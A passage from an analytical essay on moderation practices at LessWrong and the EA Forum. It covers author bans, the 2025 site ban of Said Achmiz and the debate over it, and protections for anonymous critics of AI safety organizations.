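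Commenters on Ngo's post argued about Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, which urged nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. Some readers took this as a suggestion to consider starting a nuclear war. One commenter thought most people couldn't follow such a complicated sentence unless they already understood deterrence. Another replied that five minutes' thought would have shown which sentences people were likely to misread, and that clearer wording would have taken little effort.

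### Do stated norms change behavior?

Older evidence suggests that rules can change how people comment, at least when the rules are concrete. In 2016 J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, Reddit's large science forum, on an experiment that he published in 2019. Some discussions opened with a notice that the forum had 1,200 moderators and that they would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The notice raised a first-time commenter's chance of following the rules from 52.5% to about 61%, and also affected who chose to take part.

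Even with the notice, moderators would have removed roughly four in ten newcomers' comments. Anyone can recognize a meme or medical advice, but a newcomer told to aim for convergence on truth may not know what to change. The result supports short notices about specific conduct more than long lists of virtues.

EA Forum moderators already post similar reminders. On a heated topic likely to attract new users, Aldred pinned a reminder from Tremlett to be kind, assume good faith and not downvote someone's posts faster than one could read them.

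Newcomers also risk more when they get the tone wrong. In a warning to a user called NobodyInteresting, Addison wrote that the comment alone wouldn't normally justify a public warning, but that moderators had less tolerance for people who hadn't yet shown they could engage productively. A regular who wrote the same comment might have received a private message.

Some outsiders struggle with the style that regulars admire. When Bensinger posted a longer version of the list on the EA Forum, one commenter warned that an expert in nuclear policy would find talk of "inferential distances", with links to LessWrong, confusing and alienating. Another, a mathematician who avoids LessWrong, found that the recommended terms made conversations exhausting and that stated probabilities often gave a false impression of rigor. Bensinger answered that people can follow every element without using jargon,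 and that the norms help people from different backgrounds understand each other. That may be true of people who have learned the norms, but a nuclear expert with a good objection to a post about AI and war might leave before learning how regulars expect it to be phrased.

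## May authors ban critics from their posts?

On LessWrong, an author with enough karma can delete comments under their own posts and ban individual users from commenting there. The moderators defend this as a way to keep good writers on the site. Said Achmiz, whom authors have banned more often than anyone else, called the policy an egregious mistake in the site's design.

### How the tools work

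In February 2018 Habryka announced in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* that users with 100 karma could moderate the comments on their personal blog posts, and users with 2,000 could also moderate those on their frontpage posts. The first threshold has since fallen to 50 karma, less than two average posts earn, according to Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. The second is still 2,000, though Habryka had expected to raise it. He described the higher threshold as a compromise. The team wanted the frontpage to reflect the whole community, but if authors lost control of their comments whenever a moderator promoted a post, promotion would feel like a punishment.

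Before using the tools, an author has to pick one of three styles, which commenters see when they start typing:

- Easy Going: the author deletes only obvious spam and trolling.
- Norm Enforcing: the author tries to enforce particular rules.
- Reign of Terror: the author deletes anything they find annoying or counterproductive.

Authors can ban a user from one post or from all of their posts. They can also delete a single comment, with or without a public notice, or remove a comment and all its replies without a trace. The site sends the text of a deleted comment to its writer. Authors can also add their own guidelines.

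Achmiz immediately objected to deletions and bans that readers couldn't see. He pointed out that even Scott Alexander, who openly ran Slate Star Codex as a reign of terror, kept a public register of bans and marked them in red in the thread. Achmiz thought LessWrong needed at least a public log. One participant worried that a log would help trolls notice a ban sooner and evade it, but Habryka liked the idea, and the team built the log.

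The log lists deleted comments and the users whom authors have banned, but readers have to go looking for it. Habryka compared it to a company's accounts, which people check when they suspect something has gone wrong. A snapshot of the Alignment Forum's copy, apparently from early 2025, shows ten deletions. In three cases, commenters deleted their own comments. The other seven entries include no reason, and the log marks five of them as not public. When a user noticed that the list left out bans from years earlier, a team member explained that a redesign had accidentally removed the buttons for loading older entries.

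One commenter in 2018 saw no point in debating the tools on their merits, because Yudkowsky had made the power to block people and delete comments without trace a condition of taking part. The commenter found the 2,000 threshold suspiciously convenient, since it let Yudkowsky in and kept most other writers out, but thought the team was probably right to accept his terms. Habryka agreed that Yudkowsky's wishes had been a big consideration. He said that even before he and Yudkowsky discussed the new site, he had wanted authors to moderate their own posts, and that traceless deletion also helped against spam. For example, Eugine_Nier, who had been banned years earlier for mass downvoting, had left over 100 comments under a single post, and nobody wanted to scroll past that many deletion notices.

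### Why let authors decide?

Arnold argued in 2023 that some commenters are intolerable to one author but useful to everyone else, and that banning them from the whole site would be overkill. He also thought authors didn't owe critics access to the audience that the authors' own reputations had attracted. Ben Pace, another moderator, gave the example of a commenter who he believed had stolen money from another. The victim might not want that person replying to post after post, and moderators usually can't see what has happened between two people elsewhere. The victim could make a case to the moderators, but Pace expected many people to post less instead.

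Authors could ignore a commenter they dislike instead of banning them, but Pace thinks this works badly in a group, because other people reply to the commenter and the author loses track of the discussion. Readers may also conclude that the author has no answer.

Habryka was about 85% confident that bad commenters drive away more good critics than the threat of author bans does. He based this on hundreds of user interviews and on conversations with people who had chosen to publish elsewhere. Readers cannot check those conversations. Achmiz replied that nobody could know how many people the bans had discouraged from ever posting.

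The moderators' main reassurance is that banned critics can publish their own posts. LessWrong automatically links such a post beneath the one it criticizes, and anyone who isn't banned can mention it in the comments. Habryka doesn't think it is very sad if a critique goes unread because the critic can't find anyone willing to post the link. He also thinks good criticism gets more attention as a post than as a comment, because karma sorts posts well, while most comments get too few votes for their karma to mean much.

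### What does a ban take away?

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doesn't trust authors to judge their own critics. He argues that authors often decide on a ban just after reading a harsh comment, when they are most likely to be biased, and that the power tempts them to silence their best critics. Dai has sometimes mistaken a critique for a bad comment, then reconsidered after other people upvoted it and found that it had a point. An author who deletes such a comment loses the chance to reconsider it.

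Losing even a few critics can also make it much less likely that anyone finds a flaw in a post. Dai wrote in 2023 that finding a flaw in a new cryptographic idea often takes hundreds of hours of work, and that the flaw can be fatal. Dai needed months or years to find problems in the first version of updateless decision theory. The people who will spend that long on someone else's argument are often the ones who doubt it most. Suppose two doubters each have a 40% chance of finding the flaw in a post, and three other readers each have a 10% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one reader finds it is about 74% with the doubters and 27% without them.

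The doubters could still write their own posts, but Achmiz thought a discussion carried on in posts loses most of the benefits of comments. Commenters can argue about several parts of a post at once, and anyone can quickly correct a misquotation where people will see the correction. Someone with one good paragraph to add will write a comment but rarely a whole post. Automatic rate limits make it harder still for newcomers, who are allowed far fewer posts than comments.

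Readers also lose information when authors ban critics. A lack of objections to a post is some evidence that it is sound, but only if its most likely critics were free to comment. Dai pointed out that many readers don't know about author bans or forget about them.

Achmiz and Dai both proposed ways for authors to avoid people without silencing them. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong that Achmiz helped build, has an ignore button that collapses a user's comments only for the person who clicks it. Under Dai's version, the site would hide a muted user's comments from the author and flag them for everyone else, along with any replies. Pace warmed slightly to muting but still preferred two separate conversations. Habryka had sketched a second comment section at the bottom of the page but found all of his drafts awkward and confusing.

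Habryka's deeper objection was that a muted critic would still get the author's audience. He thinks authors attract nearly all the attention by doing good work, so they should have some control over who else benefits from that attention. Achmiz thinks criticism should be as easy to find as the work it criticizes. When he reads a convincing idea, he first wants to know what other people think is wrong with it. A better mute button wouldn't settle this, because Achmiz wants critics to reach the author's readers and Habryka wants the author to be able to prevent that.

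### Posts that propose rules for everyone

Author bans are hardest to defend when the post is about how everyone should argue. When Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* in early 2023, Davis couldn't comment on it. Sabien had blocked Davis for writing "This is insane" under an unfinished draft that had gone public by accident, and said he didn't want another exchange of that kind. Achmiz could comment at first, but Sabien seems to have blocked him around the time the two argued under Davis's reply to the post, according to the timeline in Arnold's *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023).

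When the team announced tighter moderation that April, a user suggested Sabien's list as a standard for the site. Achmiz objected that LessWrong shouldn't adopt a post as its standard if some members in good standing couldn't discuss it. By his count, the users banned from commenting there had about three times as much karma combined as Sabien. A moderator who admired the list agreed that if the team made it official, they should copy the text into a new post with a separate ban list. Achmiz wanted this done before the team decided, since a later discussion couldn't change the outcome.

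Sabien then published *Killing Socrates*, which criticized a style of commenting without naming anyone. Commenters named Achmiz and debated whether he was good or bad for LessWrong, in a thread where he couldn't answer them.

Arnold still supported author bans, but they worried him more the closer a post came to changing the site's norms, and most of all when the post applied those norms to a particular person. He leaned towards a rule that posts with at least as much influence on norms as Sabien's list must be open to comments from everyone. He accepted that this would make such posts less rewarding to write. LessWrong had no way to let a banned user comment on just one of an author's posts, so the team would have had to build one.

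There is no sign that the team adopted the rule. It did let authors exempt rate-limited users from their limits on the author's own posts, but this helps a critic only if the author wants to hear from them. When Dai asked in 2025 which author bans were acceptable, a moderator worked through several hypothetical cases and mentioned no exception for posts about norms. Davis didn't mention one either when describing the tools in 2026, so an author could apparently still do what Sabien did.

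### The argument reopens in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Achmiz criticized a post by Gordon that Pace took to be endorsing religion, and Gordon banned him. Achmiz's comment had 39 karma and was among the most popular on the site at the time, which doesn't fit well with Habryka's view that karma does little for the visibility of comments. Habryka recounts in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that Achmiz and others then called Gordon a coward on Achmiz's own page for short posts. Dai took up the general question under the 2018 announcement, starting a thread of about 61,000 words.

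Pace had agreed with Achmiz's comment but thought it was fine for Gordon to ban someone who was "repeatedly obtuse yet snide". Pace had been about to raise a similar objection himself, so he didn't think readers needed Achmiz to make it. Achmiz replied that he often saw a bad post, waited for somebody else to point out the problem, and found that nobody did.

The moderators conceded part of Dai's case. Pace said that, unlike Habryka, he worried about bans suppressing criticism, and he liked the idea of displaying critical posts above the comments to compensate. Another moderator said that if an author banned their only critic and the critic left the site, the moderators might take away the author's power to ban and invite the critic back. If an author banned three strong critics, this moderator expected the critics to write a joint reply that might well earn more karma than the original post.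 Habryka said he would change the system if many authors made bans that seemed crazy to him, but he had looked through the register and found almost none that he wouldn't have approved.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Habryka already thought many authors should ban Achmiz. He also rejected having moderators decide each case, since he would have approved nearly all the bans anyway. Dai suspected that the team kept the feature to please valued authors who disliked losing status to their critics, and had convinced itself that it had other reasons. Habryka maintained that people who write good posts should get some say over the culture around them. Dai openly disliked the arrangement but was willing to accept it if LessWrong couldn't otherwise keep those authors.

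The moderators also limit what banned critics may do elsewhere. They don't want authors to suffer for every ban, and one of them objected to anything that predictably makes authors feel that any use of the feature is illegitimate. People may criticize a particular ban if they make clear that they aren't attacking all bans. This is hard for someone who has just been banned, and harder for someone who, like Achmiz, opposes all bans. Davis read what Achmiz had written on his own page after various bans and found it reasonable. For example, Achmiz had noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion, and had published a comment that the site had refused to post. Habryka judged Achmiz's conduct very differently and banned him from the whole site that August.

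### How often do authors use the tools?

LessWrong doesn't seem to have published totals for author bans or deletions, but the moderators say both are rare. Davis reported that eight users had banned Achmiz. Nobody else has been banned by nearly as many, so most critics have probably never been banned. Dai thought this rarity counted against the feature, because a tool few authors use can't do much for the quality of discussion, yet every critic has to take it into account. Habryka replied that LessWrong would probably be better if more authors felt comfortable moderating, and that doing the work for them had been a considerable burden on moderators. One writer with these powers had left elaborate misreadings in place because deleting them would have looked unsympathetic, and wanted an option to turn off comments entirely.

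Authors sometimes ban people whose criticism could help them. TsviBT once banned Dai without warning, thinking a ban was much like blocking someone on Twitter. TsviBT lifted the ban a day later and wrote a post about the dispute, citing TsviBT's own behavior as one example of the problem. A moderator thought the episode had ended reasonably well, but that Dai had deserved more effort before a ban, as one of about 20 people who could contribute much on some of TsviBT's subjects. TsviBT suggested putting an explanation of what bans are for next to the ban button, and the moderator agreed that authors needed clearer guidance.

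The EA Forum gives authors similar control over their own posts, but doesn't seem to publish figures on its use either. Readers can easily find only the bans made by moderators, which the forum lists on a public page, usually with a reason, whereas LessWrong authors don't have to give a reason for banning someone from their posts.

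## What happens when criticism is blunt and persistent?

In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz had commented there since 2010, and his 4,500 or so comments had helped earn him about 17,000 karma. Many were short requests for a definition or an example. Habryka banned him for the cumulative effect of his comments on the people who received them, and didn't accuse him of spam or threats.

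### Eight years of warnings

Moderators first warned Achmiz around 2017, after a user asked why so few people used Double Crux, a technique for resolving disagreements, and he answered that its origin at the Center for Applied Rationality counted against it. They told him to write more tactfully or leave. He said the site wasn't worth that much effort to him. He neither changed nor left, and the moderators let the matter drop.

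In 2018 Achmiz commented on *Zetetic Explanation*, a post in which Benjamin Hoffman used yeast to show how teaching can equip people to deal with real things. Hoffman complained that school lessons had no connection with students' everyday lives, and also that they didn't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted both remarks and added only "Hm." When asked what he meant, he said he saw a contradiction, since those stories are fiction.

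After a long argument in the comments, Ben Pace gave Achmiz an official warning. Pace thought that a site needs people who produce ideas as well as people who test them, and that aggressive, low-effort criticism would drive away the writers before the team had built a better way of testing their work. Achmiz would be suspended for a month if he again demanded a lot of interpretive labor (the work of figuring out what another person means) from an author and gave little in return. Among the moderators, Arnold wrote in 2023 that the warning had more or less worked for a while, but Habryka wrote in 2025 that it had changed nothing.

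Achmiz's 2023 conflict with Duncan Sabien grew out of the dispute over Sabien's discussion guidelines. In *Killing Socrates*, Sabien accused people who comment as Achmiz did of destroying "gardens of collaborative inquiry". Socrates questioned Athenians until they could no longer defend their beliefs, and Athens put him to death. Arnold considered the post a thinly veiled attempt to turn the site against Achmiz.

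Arnold suspended both men until they reached an agreement with the team. He thought both obeyed the moderators' explicit instructions, but each was trying to be a good member of a kind of community that the team didn't want LessWrong to become. They had drawn more complaints than almost anyone else since the relaunch. No single comment by Achmiz seemed bad enough to act on, but Arnold thought the damage added up. He eventually limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.

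Habryka saw an improvement that lasted a few months. After the summer 2025 argument over Gordon's author ban, he gave up. He allowed Achmiz to keep commenting in one thread for two weeks, then left the technical block switched off because he trusted Achmiz to stay away.

### Habryka's case for the ban

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka reports that when users told him about LessWrong's culture, they gave one of two descriptions more than half the time. Some valued the site because it forces people to get their arguments together. Others said they could work hard on a post only to see commenters pick apart a minor point and imply that the author was a fool. Habryka thinks both descriptions are accurate, and that Achmiz's comments had often helped to form both impressions. He gives no counts, so these claims rest on his recollection.

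Habryka describes two states that online groups tend to drift into, which he calls attractors. In the sneer attractor, people mock others without saying exactly what is wrong with them, so each reader can supply their own reason and the group seems to agree. In the LinkedIn attractor, people protect each other's reputations and treat criticism as bad manners, so nobody can find out who is good at their job. His example is hospital doctors who band together against a trial that would show which of them are most effective. He grants that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, but thinks he pushed it substantially towards sneering.

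Habryka's best guess is that finding an answer readers will accept takes an author about five times as long as it takes a critic to ask the question. If so, a persistent critic can overwhelm any author, however good the author's work is.

If a critic writes ten comments on a post and spends ten minutes on each, the comments take an hour and forty minutes. At Habryka's ratio of five to one, replying to all ten takes the author eight hours and twenty minutes. Nobody has measured the ratio, and if it is two to one, the replies take three hours and twenty minutes. An author who answers only the two best comments spends an hour and forty minutes at Habryka's ratio, the same as the critic.

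The critic can also imply an accusation through an ambiguous question. In a mathematics seminar, someone may politely ask how the speaker got from one step to the next, either sincerely or to point out a flaw. Listeners can usually tell which from the tone of voice, and they lose respect for a person who keeps asking questions with easy answers. Habryka argues that people come and go online, and few of them see the pattern. An author who objects to the implied accusation is told that it was only a question.

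He uses an argument from economics to justify a heavy penalty for this. If someone gains *G* from an offense and moderators catch it with probability *p*, a penalty *P* deters the offense only if *p* × *P* is greater than *G*, so *P* must be greater than *G*/*p*. If moderators catch one case in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. But when hostility is hard to prove, moderators are also more likely to punish someone who really was just asking, and the formula leaves out the harm from those mistakes.

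Habryka's last point is that votes deep in a thread can mislead an author. Many people vote on a top-level comment, but he believes that about three replies down, almost all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz. If the moderators don't vote, Achmiz's replies rise and the author's fall, and the author mistakes the scores for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka hasn't checked the voting records, and he wouldn't ban anyone for this reason alone. The small number of voters can also work in the moderators' favor. Achmiz said that two strong downvotes from moderators had sunk one of his replies under the announcement.

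### Rules for other commenters

Habryka drew guidelines for everyone from the case. Commenters are partly responsible for what readers think their comments imply. An occasional misreading is fine, but if a substantial share of commenters keep finding a meaning that the writer denies, the writer is accountable for it, especially when the ambiguity helps them in a dispute. Moderators may act on the general feel of someone's comments even if they can't say which words produced it. This makes a mistaken judgment hard to contest, because the accused has no specific sentence to defend.

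Moderators also don't allow people to win arguments by wearing others down. Someone with several free hours a day can outlast nearly anyone by politely repeating a point. Moderators will look at how often a prolific commenter says something the moderators consider valuable, and will be stricter if the comments mostly try to prove that someone else did wrong. They still want people to press evasive authors on important questions.

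Moderators are more patient with critics who have done useful work for the site. Achmiz built readthesequences.com, which hosts Yudkowsky's founding essays, and GreaterWrong, and he worked on Gwern's website. Habryka says this work raised the threshold for a ban very substantially. An equally blunt outsider who knows a lot about AI but has built nothing for the community can't expect the eight years of warnings that Achmiz got.

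### Achmiz's reply

Achmiz objected to Habryka's claim that he had spent about a hundred hours in most years trying to get Achmiz to "understand and learn" how to comment well. Achmiz argued that this assumed Habryka was right and Achmiz was slow to see it, when they disagreed about how a forum should be run. He said he could equally claim to have spent years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum. Habryka thought that would be perfectly fair, since he had written "by my lights".

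Achmiz also disputed Habryka's claim that Achmiz had done little of the thinking in the rest of the thread under Hoffman's post. He counted more than a dozen further comments of his own there, almost 6,000 words, explaining his objection. He said the moderators themselves had started most of the enormous threads about his behavior and kept them going. He read Pace's 2018 comment as an announcement of how moderators would vote, which contained no request he could have refused. He denied ever calling for anyone to punish authors who used their moderation tools.

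Achmiz's best argument was against Habryka's comparison of him to a seminar participant who wastes time with questions that have easy answers. He invited readers to look up all his comments that amounted to "Examples?" and count how many authors had readily supplied some. If most authors couldn't, the comparison fails.

Besides the ignore button, he suggested alternatives to a ban such as sections of the site with different standards of rigor or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka answered that his guidelines were explicit rules, though he expected Achmiz to dislike them.

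### Davis's defense of unwelcome corrections

Zack M. Davis's *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, published in May 2026, is 18,000 words long. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, compliments him by comparing him to Socrates, on the grounds that Achmiz knows what he doesn't know and will say so.

Davis thinks LessWrong's culture can't fit one of the two descriptions without the other, because a forum can force people to get their arguments together only if commenters point out whatever is wrong. That includes errors the author considers minor, which readers may otherwise believe. Davis also noticed that the unhappy users Habryka described didn't say their critics were mistaken.

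Davis supports this with a personal example. Readers had misunderstood the end of a post that Davis had worked on for months, so Davis emailed Achmiz an explanation and a series of rewrites. Achmiz kept finding them confusing and pointed out flaws in an analogy that Davis loved. Davis eventually cut the analogy, and thinks most people would have sensed the fondness for it and not objected. A commenter on the essay replied that, by Davis's own account, the clearer passage was also less engaging, and that a post does no good if people stop reading it.

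Davis also argues that the ban on Achmiz conflicts with Habryka's own principles. Habryka had praised the idea that nobody owns their reputation and that a site shouldn't accommodate authors who are anxious about criticism, yet he banned Achmiz partly because authors ended up dejected. Davis sees the ban as based on feelings, and argues that hurt feelings don't make a comment false or irrelevant and that a forum devoted to reasoning should expect people to develop some fortitude.

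Davis thinks Habryka also misread his own main example, and that "Hm" was a terse but relevant objection to Hoffman's argument. Later in the thread, Hoffman said his post enabled readers to make hard cider, and Achmiz cited instructions according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka treated this as an insinuation and didn't discuss whether it was true. In 2018 Habryka had called a 750-word comment by Achmiz in the same thread "a great comment", which is hard to reconcile with his later account of it.

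On the effort ratio, Davis replies that checking an idea is usually easier than producing it, and that an honest author should be glad to have others check it. Readers can downvote stupid questions, and a good answer tends to earn much more karma than the question, which makes up for the author's extra work. This holds only if enough people read and vote on the answer, and Habryka thinks too few do so deep in a thread.

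Davis doubts that moderators would have liked Achmiz better if he had been openly rude. Habryka had said that the trouble was passive aggression, not straightforward aggression. But when Davis wrote in July 2025 that the team shouldn't pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could get a user banned in other threads. Davis concludes, with less confidence than he has in his other claims, that the real offense is thinking badly of the wrong people. Habryka could consistently want critics to object openly but without contempt, though he declined to spell out which kinds of directness he would allow.

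Authors who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their own posts, and eight had done so. Davis thinks the moderators should have publicized this option, and one commenter who had complained about Achmiz didn't know it existed.

### Answers to Davis

Habryka replied that he had never objected to hurt feelings. Graves, who sits on Lightcone's board, argued that a minimum of social grace helps a community find the truth. He gave the example of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660, whose members were careful of each other's feelings because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. He thought Achmiz and Davis gave this concern no weight, while the moderators were trying to decide how much it deserved. Davis had always understood that the Society succeeded through experiment and its refusal to take anyone's word for things.

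In Anna Salamon's reading of early sources, good manners made blunt checking possible among the founders of modern science. Gentlemen of the time might fight a duel over an accusation of lying, so the founders made it normal to repeat one another's experiments. They reported that their own attempt had come out differently and said nothing about the other man's honor. Salamon cautioned that she had read these sources about 20 years ago.

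Another commenter suggested that the two sides had different kinds of comment in mind. Some corrections help even when everyone can see what the author meant, such as pointing out that a proof starts a sum at 0 when it should start at 1. Others don't help, such as telling someone who needs to "fill my car with gas" that gas goes in the tank and not on the seats. The commenter thought "Hm" was the unhelpful kind. Davis suspected that many authors call a correction pedantic because they don't want to hear it.

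Sabien disagreed that the dispute was between rigor and comfort. He had often found Achmiz's comments illogical, and he thought plenty of other users defended rigor better. He also thought it was disingenuous of Davis to recommend author bans, because Achmiz called people cowards for using them, which made them harder to use. Davis supports author bans but thinks people must be free to criticize their use.

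Another user has liked a different community for more than a decade but now rarely takes part because Achmiz is active there. The user didn't dislike him but found dealing with him tiring, and felt bad about saying so.

### Must an author reply?

Habryka's eight hours are a real burden only if authors have to answer. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that they do, at least when someone asks for a definition or an example, and that readers should assume that an author who doesn't respond is ignorant. The moderators disagreed, but most authors never saw them say so. Davis points out that Achmiz clarified the same day that the question needed an answer, but that it could come from somebody else or in a later post. In 2023 Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad, whoever had written it.

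These statements are consistent if Achmiz considers simple requests for examples worthwhile almost by definition. In that case, an author who ignores one still looks bad to him, and possibly to everyone reading the thread.

Davis argues that an author's silence is evidence, and that no rule can change this. How strong the evidence is depends on how many questions the author gets. As an invented example, suppose readers think an author is equally likely to have or lack an answer to a question. An author without an answer stays silent 95% of the time, and an author with one stays silent 20% of the time. After a silence, readers should put the chance that there is no answer at about 83%. If the author gets so many questions that even the answerable ones go unanswered 80% of the time, that chance drops to about 54%, barely above the initial 50%. The example suggests that Davis is right about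 silence in general, but that silence is much weaker evidence when a critic is persistent.

Readers may not make that adjustment. Salamon described people who see a long thread, don't read it, and conclude that the post's claim is in dispute. LessWrong could test this by showing some readers a post with an unanswered critical question under it, showing others the same post without the question, and asking both groups how much they trust the author.

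### How many good authors leave?

Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment. In June 2025 he guessed that Achmiz had discouraged more than half of the authors with over ten posts on which he had commented. He listed Yudkowsky, Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself, with "dozens of others". Davis collected what authors had said, and asked some of them directly:

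| Author | What they said about Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because he couldn't stop Achmiz from joining the discussion |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Sensed sneering in his comments and thanked the moderators for the ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Counted him among three users who made the site worse, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort |
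| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023, but had liked several of his comments by 2024 |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience |
| Jacob Falkovich | Said in 2018 that a bad impression had turned positive |

Alexander later added that he trusted Habryka's account of a conversation around 2019 in which Achmiz's name had come up. Yudkowsky didn't respond to Davis. In 2023, Arnold could recall seven complaints from users with more than 2,000 karma. One said they had left because of Achmiz, and three or four said he was an example of why they took part less.

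The evidence clearly shows that several good authors disliked Achmiz's comments and that a few wrote less because of them. It doesn't support the claim of "dozens", which rests on private conversations. Habryka defined top authors as the 50 or 100 active authors who he judged contribute most, so nobody else can check the claim exactly. Achmiz said at first that nobody had found a single genuine example, but Sabien had already told him about the essay directly, in a reply on the site. Achmiz argued that a moderator who gets some examples wrong loses credibility about the rest, and that administrators should meet a higher standard of proof than other people.

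Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained. Davis finds this odd, because anyone who believes a commenter could kill the site should expect authors to complain, and should become less confident in that belief if they don't.

Interviews with authors who have left would help, as long as the interviewer doesn't mention Achmiz first. In 2023, Sabien similarly proposed asking roughly ten former heavy contributors how they would have felt about stricter moderation. Researchers could also test the ban's effect by comparing authors whose posts Achmiz often commented on with similar authors he left alone, to see whether the first group has posted more since August 2025.

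Such a comparison should also count what the site has lost. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said before the ban that it would make LessWrong about 5% less valuable to her. She has got less out of the site since, but can't say how much of that is due to the ban. Davis now posts general writing elsewhere first and only links to it from LessWrong. Another user had considered writing a long post about some strange beliefs concerning language models so that others could check them, but expected downvotes and silence, and thought of the ban. Someone replied that Achmiz had hardly ever commented on AI, so his absence probably made little difference to that post. His absence may still affect whether other critics think blunt questions are welcome.

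### Can the criticism survive better manners?

Arnold wanted to keep Achmiz's criticism without the fights. He thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and the first one or two on a post were usually worthwhile, but the long exchanges that followed were the problem. If so, a permanent limit of a few comments per post might have kept most of the benefit. The 2023 limit briefly tested this, and Habryka saw better behavior for a few months afterwards.

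A commenter called Jimmy rewrote the "Hm" comment so that Achmiz asked whether the argument failed once one noticed that the stories were fiction, and what he was missing. This version makes the same objection but allows that Achmiz may have misunderstood. It takes about ten seconds longer to write.

Salamon, who found Achmiz helpful and would have kept him, saw a similar pattern in Achmiz's other threads. People often use a concept that works for them but can't yet define it. Achmiz would ask what sounded like a beginner's question about it. The author would give a rough answer meant for a friendly reader, and then have to defend it as if it were a proof. If Achmiz had said at the start that he doubted the concept, authors could have admitted that they couldn't define it and carried on using it. Much writing about AI risk depends on such half-defined concepts, so both the question and the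 way someone asks it matter.

Achmiz had told the moderators that he couldn't change his style but would obey specific rules. Davis doubts that a gentler Achmiz would have been as useful, since people who know when to soften a criticism also know when to drop it. Knowing what to expect might help authors, since Falkovich minded the harshness much less once he knew that it was deliberate and that Achmiz wasn't singling him out. Habryka considered putting a permanent notice on Achmiz's profile to warn authors about his style, but thought it would cause lasting hostility and that many people would find it cruel.

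In 2023 Gwern defended the shortest of these comments, arguing that asking for examples was one of the skills LessWrong most lacked and that authors who had none should say so. Sabien agreed that the question was normal and helpful, but objected to people who spend more than 85% of their time on the site asking others to do work and hardly ever do any themselves. Achmiz's comments are public, so anyone could check whether that describes him and what share of his requests for examples authors could easily meet. Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's essay gives either figure.

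## Can critics write anonymously?

The EA Forum lets critics write anonymously and forbids other users to reveal who they are. Some critics of AI safety organizations leave their names off because they may be risking their next job or grant, whereas criticizing a stranger's post risks downvotes or, at worst, a ban.

### What the rules protect

On the EA Forum, people may write under a pseudonym and have more than one account. According to Lizka Vaintrob's guide to norms, moderators encourage real names because they help the community bond, and they discourage routine use of throwaway accounts. Users may not reveal the real name of anyone who is anonymous on the Forum or elsewhere online. A user who suspects that an account belongs to an impostor or a banned person can contact the moderators. LessWrong also has a long tradition of pseudonyms, and some of its most respected writers, such as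 Gwern, use one.

A person with several accounts may not vote twice or use one account to repeat an opinion they have given from another. EA Forum moderators once banned eight accounts that one user had voted with.

Moderators can look up votes when they suspect abuse, and can see the IP address behind each post or comment. They promise to use this information only against sockpuppets (extra accounts that pose as other people), mass downvoting and ban evasion, or when they have severe safety concerns. They never share IP addresses, but they may explain a ban publicly even if that reveals something about the user's identity. One EA Forum user disliked learning how much moderators could see, and became less inclined to put sensitive information in private messages.

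A critic therefore has to trust the staff. That may be hard for someone who wants to criticize Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, because it has supplied most of the funding for CEA, which employs the staff.

### Why critics hide

AI safety is a small field in which the same people often fund, employ and assess each other. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 series by an anonymous group called Omega, described such ties around Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab. About $20 million of Redwood's $21 million in funding had come from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, as did the spouse of an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Constellation, an office that Redwood ran. A researcher who criticized Redwood could expect the field's main funder to hear about it.

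Training programs can create the same problem. Omega noted that Conjecture, a London AI company, was sponsoring the local cohorts of two programs for new AI safety researchers, and that people hoping to join them might be reluctant to criticize the company.

In January 2023 a group of about ten people, posting as ConcernedEAs, gave a similar account of effective altruism in *Doing EA Better*. Most of them worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and most either had precarious grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. Prominent funders had said they valued pluralism, and the group believed them. But few fundamental critics seemed to win grants, and members had several times seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors weren't "value-aligned" enough.

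They also pointed to Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had put their names to *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticized common approaches to existential risk. The two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. According to the group, several senior figures had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders.

This testimony comes from people who already felt threatened, so it can't show how common the fear is or how often a critic loses a grant. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had ever held back a criticism, of whom, and what they thought would happen if they voiced it. Funders could also compare the success rate of applicants who had criticized them with that of similar applicants who hadn't. Critics who expect punishment will stay quiet even if funders never punish anyone.

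### Doing EA Better

In the essay, which ran to more than 20,000 words, the group argued that effective altruism was too homogeneous and hierarchical, that its leaders made decisions without enough scrutiny, and that some of its beliefs matched its donors' interests suspiciously well. It claimed that people welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate a charity program 12% higher, but resisted "deep" criticism of the movement's basic assumptions or prominent figures.

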